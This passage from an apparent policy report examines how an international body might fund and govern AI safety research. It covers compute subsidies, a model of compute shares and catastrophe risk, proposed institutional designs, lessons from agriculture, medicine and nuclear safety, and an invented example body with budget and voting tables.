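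An international body could hardly use the strongest version of this policy, because it would have to help one company, probably an American one, gain an overwhelming lead. China would not pay for this, and many other governments would fear the power it gave the winner. Jensen's own summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices alone does not look especially promising. It suggests attaching conditions, such as a discount for developers who pass a safety audit. Such a discount would reward safety directly, but only if the audit measured safety well.

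Compute given specifically for safety research avoids part of the problem, since the lab cannot openly spend it on performance. But as with a cash grant, the lab can shift some of its own resources to capability research. Eoghan Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe have also pointed out that even if the compute produces new safety knowledge, labs in a race may respond by taking more risk.

Suppose each unit of speed carries a 2 percent chance of disaster and the labs race at speed 5, so the total risk is about 10 percent. Researchers then find a method that halves the danger of each unit. The risk falls to 5 percent if the labs stay at speed 5, but only to 8 percent if they use the method to race at speed 8. If they race at speed 12, the risk rises to 12 percent, which is higher than before the discovery.

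The discovery does net harm here only if labs more than double their speed, and a shortage of chips or skilled staff might prevent that. But where fear of an accident was holding labs back, some of the benefit will probably be lost. Safety research would then do more good alongside a limit on labs' speed, which is one reason to require labs to devote a fixed share of their compute to it.

### Who should give up the compute?

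A required share has to come from somewhere. In Gan's model, the lab's shares for capability research, x, safety research, s, and customers, i, must sum to one:

x + s + i = 1.

Progress depends on capability compute raised to a power, ε, which the main scenario sets at one half. If the lab halves its capability share from 50 to 25 percent, progress at that moment slows to

√(25/50) = 0.71,

or 71 percent of its former pace. The AI Futures Project's minimums would cut the share to 5 percent, which by the same formula slows progress to about 32 percent, ignoring any help that the safety research gave to capability.

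The delay is shorter than these figures if the lab keeps buying chips. In the scenario, a lab at full speed needs 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. With a fixed supply of compute, halving the capability share would delay the finish by 7.5 months. But Gan assumes that the supply doubles every six months, so the slowed lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages and finishes only 4.1 months late.

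Safety research also has diminishing returns. Half of what the lab learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Learning, relative to its rate at the starting share of 5 percent, is therefore

y = ½ + ½ × √(s / 5%).

Raising the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by about a fifth, and raising it to 25 percent does so by about three-fifths.

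Gan then compares taking the extra compute from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service now but doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research delays better models, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each dangerous level. However, the lab also spends longer at each level, and something could go wrong in any month. In the main comparison, a unit of compute taken from capability research reduces the danger by 25 percent more than a unit taken from customers.

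Taking compute for safety from capability research can also hurt customers more than taking it from them directly, because it postpones the day when capability research ends and frees its chips. If customers could use all the freed compute at once, their share would jump to 95 percent. Delaying that jump would hurt them more than giving up compute now, so the compute for safety should come from customers. If they could use no more than their original 45 percent, the delay would hurt them little, and the compute should come from capability research. The two sources are equally good for customers when they could use 63.5 percent.

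The answer also depends on how the lab already divides its compute. When capability research takes more than 64 percent, a cut slows progress so little that capability research should contribute regardless of how much compute customers can use. Judging by Anthropic's accounts, its share could be that high. Paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, and Gan concludes that taking compute from capability research there would sacrifice less than taking it from customers. However, the other 73 percent includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so the true capability share might be below 64 percent. Capability research should also contribute if society is willing to give up a great deal of AI service, because customers value each remaining unit of compute more when they have little left.

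In Gan's best-known result, only customers give up compute. They lose 11.5 percent of the value of the service they would have received before the finish, while capability research keeps its 50 percent share throughout.

| Safety share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52% |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by the halfway point | 51% |

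Customers lose the same amount under each of the last three rules. Early safety research does more good because the knowledge reduces every later danger. Customers also lose less by waiting for the lab's early models, because those models are less capable.

The fall from 75 to 51 percent depends on the model's assumptions and is not a forecast. Gan took the 75 percent from an example by the AI Futures Project and set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would lower the risk to 40 percent, which is also the project's judgement. If safety research is less productive, the benefit is smaller. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, with the same underlying dangers, the probability of catastrophe starts at 98 percent, and a constant safety share of 14.5 percent lowers it by only about one point. The model also assumes that the danger ends when the lab finishes. If the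 monthly danger continued at its final level until further safety research reduced it, the same rule would leave the probability above 99 percent.

A reader who finds a 75 percent risk far too high can start from 25 percent, which the best customer-funded rule lowers to 14 percent. The advice about who should pay is the same in both cases, so it depends less on the starting risk, which is the most disputed number. It depends a good deal on how much customers value extra compute, which is another of Gan's assumptions.

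Gan models one lab that follows the regulator's rules and has no aims of its own. The model accounts for rivals only by limiting the delay to any capability to 12 months. It includes no international body and no outside supply of compute. To match the rise from 5 to 14.8 percent at a lab of Anthropic's size, an outside fund would need about $2.2 billion a year, more than 40 times Nvidia's yearly contribution. The fund would avoid taking compute from customers or capability research, but the labs would keep advancing at full speed.

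## What kind of body could do this without being captured?

Donors would struggle to capture a body that funds safety research, doesn't develop frontier AI and lets independent experts allocate its money. Protecting it from AI companies would be much harder, because they could influence its research without a vote or a donation by choosing who may study their models. The published designs for international AI bodies protect against donor influence better than company influence.

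### Who would pay and who would decide

Three of the main designs are for research bodies. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues) proposes the AI Safety Project, a laboratory modelled on CERN. *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (Frazier, 2024) calls for governments to pool money for "risk research", which looks for dangers that companies have no commercial reason to study. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) sets out Stanford University's plan for a Multilateral AI Research Institute, which an American commission on AI and national security had recommended in 2021.

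The other three would build frontier AI as well as study it. The International Center for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* (2025) is a blueprint for a European institution. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) describes a partnership of the United States, its allies and companies. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* presents MacAskill's plan, "Intelsat for AGI", named after the organisation that governments founded in 1964 to own the world's communications satellites. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.

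| Design | Who would pay | Who would decide | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project | Left open, though governments, labs and civil society would probably lead | Left open | Its own large supply |
| Frazier's research initiative | Member governments, into a common pool | Scientists independent of the funders | A pooled supply, though a panel that only reviewed research would need little |
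| Multilateral AI Research Institute | The US National Science Foundation first, then other governments according to their means | Governments set priorities and an expert committee picks projects | Rented at first, its own later |
| CERN for AI | The EU, member countries and companies | Member countries, with advice from two expert boards | Its own |
| Allied partnership | The United States, allies, companies and investors | The American government, after consulting the others | A shared cluster |
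| Intelsat for AGI | Countries and companies that buy shares | Countries, in proportion to their shares | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries |

The phrase "CERN for AI" causes some confusion. The AI Safety Project takes CERN as a model but would not build frontier AI, while the European institution would. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, uses the phrase for a joint effort to develop AI.

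Frazier thinks a CERN for AI is unlikely to work, partly because CERN grew out of unusual historical conditions. Particle physicists also needed a machine that no single European country wanted to pay for, and no company was building a rival one. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of CERN's largest collider at $4.75 billion, which is less than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026.

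Frazier prefers something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists regularly review climate research. The International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel now do much of this reviewing for AI, so the remaining need is for a body with money and a sound way to allocate it.

Zhang and colleagues propose an institute with the most careful division of powers. Member governments would choose broad priorities, but only an independent academic committee could approve or reject particular projects. The United States would pay to set up the institute and, at least at first, choose its chair. But the institute would do many kinds of AI research for a group of "like-minded" democracies, so it would not necessarily move research toward safety.

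### Why a safety fund should not build frontier AI

A body that built its own frontier models could study them without anyone's permission. This solves the access problem, and it is the best reason to combine the two jobs.

The first difficulty is cost. In early 2025, the International Center for Future Generations asked for €30 billion to €35 billion over three years for such a body. That is around half as much per year as Anthropic alone was spending on compute and infrastructure in mid-2026. A body that raised that much would have to show its funders that its models could compete. Its safety researchers would then have to argue with its capabilities researchers over compute, as safety researchers do in the labs.

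A joint international laboratory would also be judging its own products. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals under which only such a laboratory could train models above a certain size, so no outside scientist could legally train a comparable model to check its claims. One proposal sets the limit at 10²³ computing operations and another at 10²⁴. Belfield's figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is 2 × 10²⁵, at least 20 times either limit.

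Both American-led designs would leave the United States in charge. Belfield ranks an allied partnership above a private or purely national project on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. Allies could withdraw if they disliked American decisions, but that may not protect them once they have contributed what the United States needs. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and that the United States then excluded them from its decisions and denied them the bomb after the war.

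In MacAskill's plan, the United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and the eight other founding countries 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to all countries that follow the project's rules, and later members could buy the remaining 23 percent. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as which company builds the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes. The founders' combined 67 percent would be just enough to pass these, but no group of countries could do so without the United States.

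MacAskill accepts this imbalance to secure American participation. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the plan as giving other countries real influence over only a few decisions. That might be a reasonable way to share control of a dangerous technology, but in a research fund it would let one government set nearly all the priorities. MacAskill distinguishes the plan from a research effort devoted only to safety. He has become more hesitant about the plan, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem to him more likely to solve alignment. If he is right about those incentives, the case for a safety fund is weaker too.

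### Losing researchers and asking for access

Ho and colleagues give two reasons why even a body devoted to safety might fail. The first is that it could draw safety researchers away from the labs, where they work beside the developers, learn how a system was made, and can object before its release. A lab that lost its best safety staff to an international institute might build the same model with less care.

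Ho and colleagues suggest that researchers could hold joint posts at the institute and a lab, or advise the institute while staying at their lab. They also expect the problem to shrink if safety becomes a separate profession, as auditing is separate from running a company. Joint posts would keep expertise inside the labs, but labs would then be paying people who work inside a body that is supposed to be independent of them. Those people could safely do research and give advice, but they should not score proposals or divide the budget.

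The loss also depends on what the researchers could do before. OpenAI's alignment team reportedly had trouble getting the compute it was promised, and a researcher in that position might achieve more elsewhere. An international body could also recruit mathematicians and economists who have never worked at a lab, as the Alignment Project did.

They also warn about access to models. A visiting scientist might copy a model's weights, train an imitation on its answers or work out how the lab built it. Labs therefore have commercial reasons to refuse access, and governments may worry about the technology spreading. Ho and colleagues propose limiting membership, dividing information so that no visitor sees everything, and matching each scientist's access to what the research needs. Scientists can develop many tests with the same access as paying customers. Those who study a model's internals need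 the weights, but an older, less sensitive model may be enough.

These answers have drawbacks. Limited membership would probably exclude Chinese scientists, and a lab could use the membership limits to exclude anyone else it disliked. Older models may also lack faults that the newest one has.

It would also help to have a rule under which a lab gives the international body a fixed amount of access and the body chooses the scientists who use it. As with untied money, the lab could decide how much to give but not which critics received it. Labs might offer less access on these terms than they would to researchers they had picked themselves.

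### Which lessons carry over from crops and medicines

Frontier models are the labs' main products, so a body that needs access to them starts with less bargaining power than CGIAR or the health partnerships had. But funders still get their best terms from partners who need the money, as CEPI did with universities and small firms. An AI fund would therefore have the most control over university research on models that anyone can download.

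Company money does not always threaten independence. Frazier points to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, where a core group of fewer than ten engineers and scientists crash-tests new cars and publishes the results. Insurers fund it because safer cars mean fewer claims, so they gain from accurate tests even when the results embarrass a carmaker. By the same reasoning, insurers, banks and hospitals that depend on AI would be safer donors to an AI fund than the labs that sell the technology.

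Secrecy is a bigger obstacle in AI research than it was in agriculture, where breeders in rival countries could plant the same wheat. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. They still think joint safety research might succeed where other initiatives fail, because no country benefits when its rival loses control of an AI system. Free publication is therefore still a good default for methods, but models and ways around their safeguards need more protection.

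AI research also moves much faster than agricultural research. An alignment fund that took 18 months to approve its first programmes, as CGIAR's Fund did, would be choosing projects on models that labs had already replaced. Long-term funding still matters because researchers need secure jobs and some theoretical work takes years. The fund therefore has to commit money for the long term while deciding quickly on individual experiments.

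The International Center for Future Generations borrows a method for this from ARPA, the American defence research agency behind the forerunner of the internet. Programme directors get a budget and wide freedom to find teams and start projects. Decisions can be made within weeks, but the quality of the research depends heavily on the directors, as it does at Resolution.

The hardest difference to deal with is that AI safety is difficult to measure. Farmers could weigh a harvest, and medicines regulators could judge a trial. Scholefield and colleagues describe the testing of AI models as an immature science, and note that Britain's AI Security Institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A fund can therefore drop weak projects at set stages, as the health partnerships do, only where a failure is narrow and measurable. For everything else, it would do better to support several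 competing approaches and pay separate teams to repeat important experiments.

### A smaller model from nuclear safety

Governments already have a simpler way to run joint safety research on another dangerous technology, nuclear power. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD group of mostly rich countries, lets any interested countries share the cost of a particular study, such as how fire spreads between rooms in a power station or how molten fuel eats through concrete. NEA's *Nuclear Safety Research Joint Projects* counts close to 60 completed projects, in a series that began in 1958 at the Halden reactor in Norway.

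Each project's mandate lasts a few years, and the partners can renew it. A series of experiments on reactor cooling, for example, ran in four phases between 2004 and 2020. Partners can contribute equipment or staff as well as money. They usually keep the results to themselves for three years after a project ends, then release them on request to researchers at organisations in NEA's member countries.

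Every contribution is earmarked, which at CGIAR left important work without money. Earmarking seems to do less harm here because nobody expects one project to cover the whole field, and a standing committee on reactor safety watches for gaps. When reviews have found that an essential test facility might close, countries have set up joint projects to keep it running. Countries also have a reason to pay because those that contribute nothing have to wait for the results to be published. NEA (2024) credits the projects with supporting safety rules and making them more alike around the world, but the agency is describing its own work.

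A few governments could start similar projects on AI without a treaty or a new headquarters. They might share the cost of reproducing a serious AI incident, or of repeating a well-known experiment on several models. A three-year delay in releasing the results would be far too long, because most of them would be out of date, but a few months might be enough to reward the countries that paid. Nuclear safety is easier to cooperate on in one respect, because learning how molten fuel behaves does little to make a rival's reactors more powerful, whereas some alignment methods improve a rival's AI.

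### What each safeguard would cost

At CGIAR, donors took over by tying their gifts to particular projects. The most direct answer is to require each donor to leave a minimum share untied. Some donors would refuse and leave, but a fund can lose a good deal of money this way and still have more freedom. Suppose it receives $100 million, of which $25 million is untied, and then requires every donor to untie at least half. If donors who give half of the money leave, the fund still has at least $25 million to spend as it likes. In general, a fund with an untied share a that introduces a minimum of m has at least as much untied money as before if it keeps a fraction of its income equal to

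a / m.

The lost money might also have paid for useful work. The rule also fails if donors can get the same influence by another route, as they did through CGIAR's Window 3, so the body would have to refuse separate projects that donors choose and pay for.

A reserve that funds the gaps donors leave can offset their remaining preferences. CGIAR's reserve depended on the World Bank, which owned the money and could change the rule for allocating it. An AI body should own its reserve and write the rule into its founding agreement. Some donors will still give less because, as donors said at CGIAR, a gift to their favourite topic only frees other money to go elsewhere.

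An endowment would make the reserve more secure. Zhang and colleagues recommend one for their institute and describe a science foundation that the United States and Israel endowed equally in the 1970s. Nobody has added to that endowment since 1984, and the foundation regards the rising cost of research as its greatest challenge. A body would also need an endowment of $2.5 billion to spend $100 million a year indefinitely, assuming a 4 percent return after inflation. If advanced AI may arrive within a decade, locking away that much money looks unwise. Donors could instead pay two years in advance, so that they couldn't threaten to cut off funding immediately.

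Expert control over allocation protects a fund from its donors, but experts have interests too, as did the malaria researchers who promoted their own treatment to WHO. A panel of alignment researchers would probably favour the approaches they had spent their careers on, and the field is small enough that many would be judging friends. Fixed terms, members from other subjects and a share of money for unlisted topics would help, but they would also slow the panel down and make some of its judgements less informed. Governments may give less money to a body whose experts they cannot overrule, though they could override a panel that only advises, as in the European blueprint.

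The companies could give money but have no vote, which would stop a company executive from helping to choose the board, as one did at CEPI. MacAskill's plan already lets companies own shares without voting rights. But removing companies' votes gives the other shareholders a larger share of the vote. If companies bought 10 of the 23 percent of shares on sale, and the project counted only shares with votes, the American share of the vote would rise from 52 to 58 percent. A fund that denies companies a vote therefore also needs to limit its largest government's share of the vote. Lab staff know which methods they could use, and they can give that advice without voting.

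Publishing conflicts of interest is easy and would let outsiders see who stood to gain from a decision, but it would not remove the conflicts. Many alignment researchers have worked for a lab, own shares in one or hope for a job there, so a panel could declare everything and still favor the labs. Banning voting members from holding lab shares or taking lab salaries would be a stronger safeguard, but the body would lose some of the best-qualified judges. The body should also publish the terms on which companies give it access. Some labs would probably refuse to sign, since CEPI dropped a similar promise about its contracts after companies objected to its rules.

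Finally, the body could have an end date. McCalla complained that CGIAR never got rid of its old structures, and MacAskill would replace the Intelsat arrangement five years after AGI arrives or in 2045, whichever comes first. A body that expects to close has to persuade people that it deserves to continue. But its best staff may leave as the date approaches, and donors can use the renewal to demand changes that the ordinary rules forbid. Partners have kept NEA's Halden programme going for almost seventy years, which suggests that renewal need not be hard for useful work, but could also mean that partners rarely close anything.

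### An illustration

This example body and all its numbers are invented to show how the rules would work together. The body receives $300 million a year and lasts for six years. Governments and foundations may earmark at most half of what they give, and only for a broad theme. Companies may not earmark anything. A panel of 12 experts draws up the plan, and the body uses money without earmarks to fund the parts that earmarked gifts don't cover.

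| Purpose | Panel's plan | Tied gifts | Untied money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising AI systems more capable than people | $90 million | $20 million | $70 million |
| Detecting deception, including from a model's internals | $80 million | $35 million | $45 million |
| Better tests, and repeating earlier experiments | $60 million | $55 million | $5 million |
| Topics that the panel did not list | $30 million | 0 | $30 million |
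| Reserve for problems that appear during the year | $15 million | 0 | $15 million |
| Running costs | $25 million | 0 | $25 million |
| Total | $300 million | $110 million | $190 million |

Here the donors like tests, which are easy to explain to taxpayers, and care less about supervising very capable systems. The plan survives because the body refuses tied gifts beyond what a theme needs. If Pᵢ is the plan for each line and Dᵢ the tied gifts to it, then as long as no Dᵢ exceeds its Pᵢ and the plan adds up to total income,

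sum of (Pᵢ − Dᵢ) = total income − tied gifts = untied money.

The untied money is therefore always exactly enough, whereas the World Bank's top-ups could run out. If a donor offered another $20 million for tests, the body could accept only $5 million of it for that theme. The donor could give the other $15 million untied or keep it.

A council supervises the panel. Its votes do not simply follow the money:

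| Member | Yearly contribution | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Largest government | $60 million | 20 |
| Four other governments | $30 million each | 10 each |
| Foundations, together | $80 million | 15 |
| Companies, together | $40 million | 0 |
| Representatives of countries that give nothing | 0 | 25 |
| Total | $300 million | 100 |

The council cannot amend the panel's plan, but it can reject the whole plan with 67 votes. Last year's allocation then continues until the panel produces a new plan. The donor governments and foundations have 75 votes in total, so they could reject a plan if they all agreed. If even one government disagreed, the others would have at most 65 votes and would need support from countries that give nothing. Donors can therefore stop a panel they have all lost confidence in, but no single donor can direct it.

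National science academies nominate candidates for the panel, and the council elects members from their list for a single three-year term. At least four members come from outside AI safety, and none may own shares in a frontier lab or take its money. Programme directors can award up to $1 million within three weeks, and the panel reviews their choices afterwards. Donors pay two years in advance. If the largest government donor leaves in protest, its money lasts for those two years, and then income falls by a fifth. The body closes after six years unless a two-thirds vote renews it following an outside review. Either way, it pays out the grants it has already awarded.

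This arrangement requires $600 million from donors at the start, and a government that wants credit for its own national priorities would get little from joining. A smaller group could run a few NEA-style projects for much less.

The strongest objection is that the companies could decide much of what the body studies even without votes. The body would ask each lab for access that its panel could give to any qualified scientist, including the lab's critics. A lab could decline and offer access directly to researchers it preferred. The panel could then fund any research it liked on older models, but the labs would choose who studied the newest ones. Stricter rules could make this worse, because a lab has little reason to deal with the body if it has no vote, has no say over visitors and must publish its terms.

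Spending $300 million a year also wouldn't buy much cooperation from a company that spends $22 billion a year on compute. The body could relax its terms, as CEPI did, and accept more influence from the labs in return for access. Governments could instead require the labs to admit its researchers, but the body would then depend on the kind of compulsion that steering is supposed to avoid.
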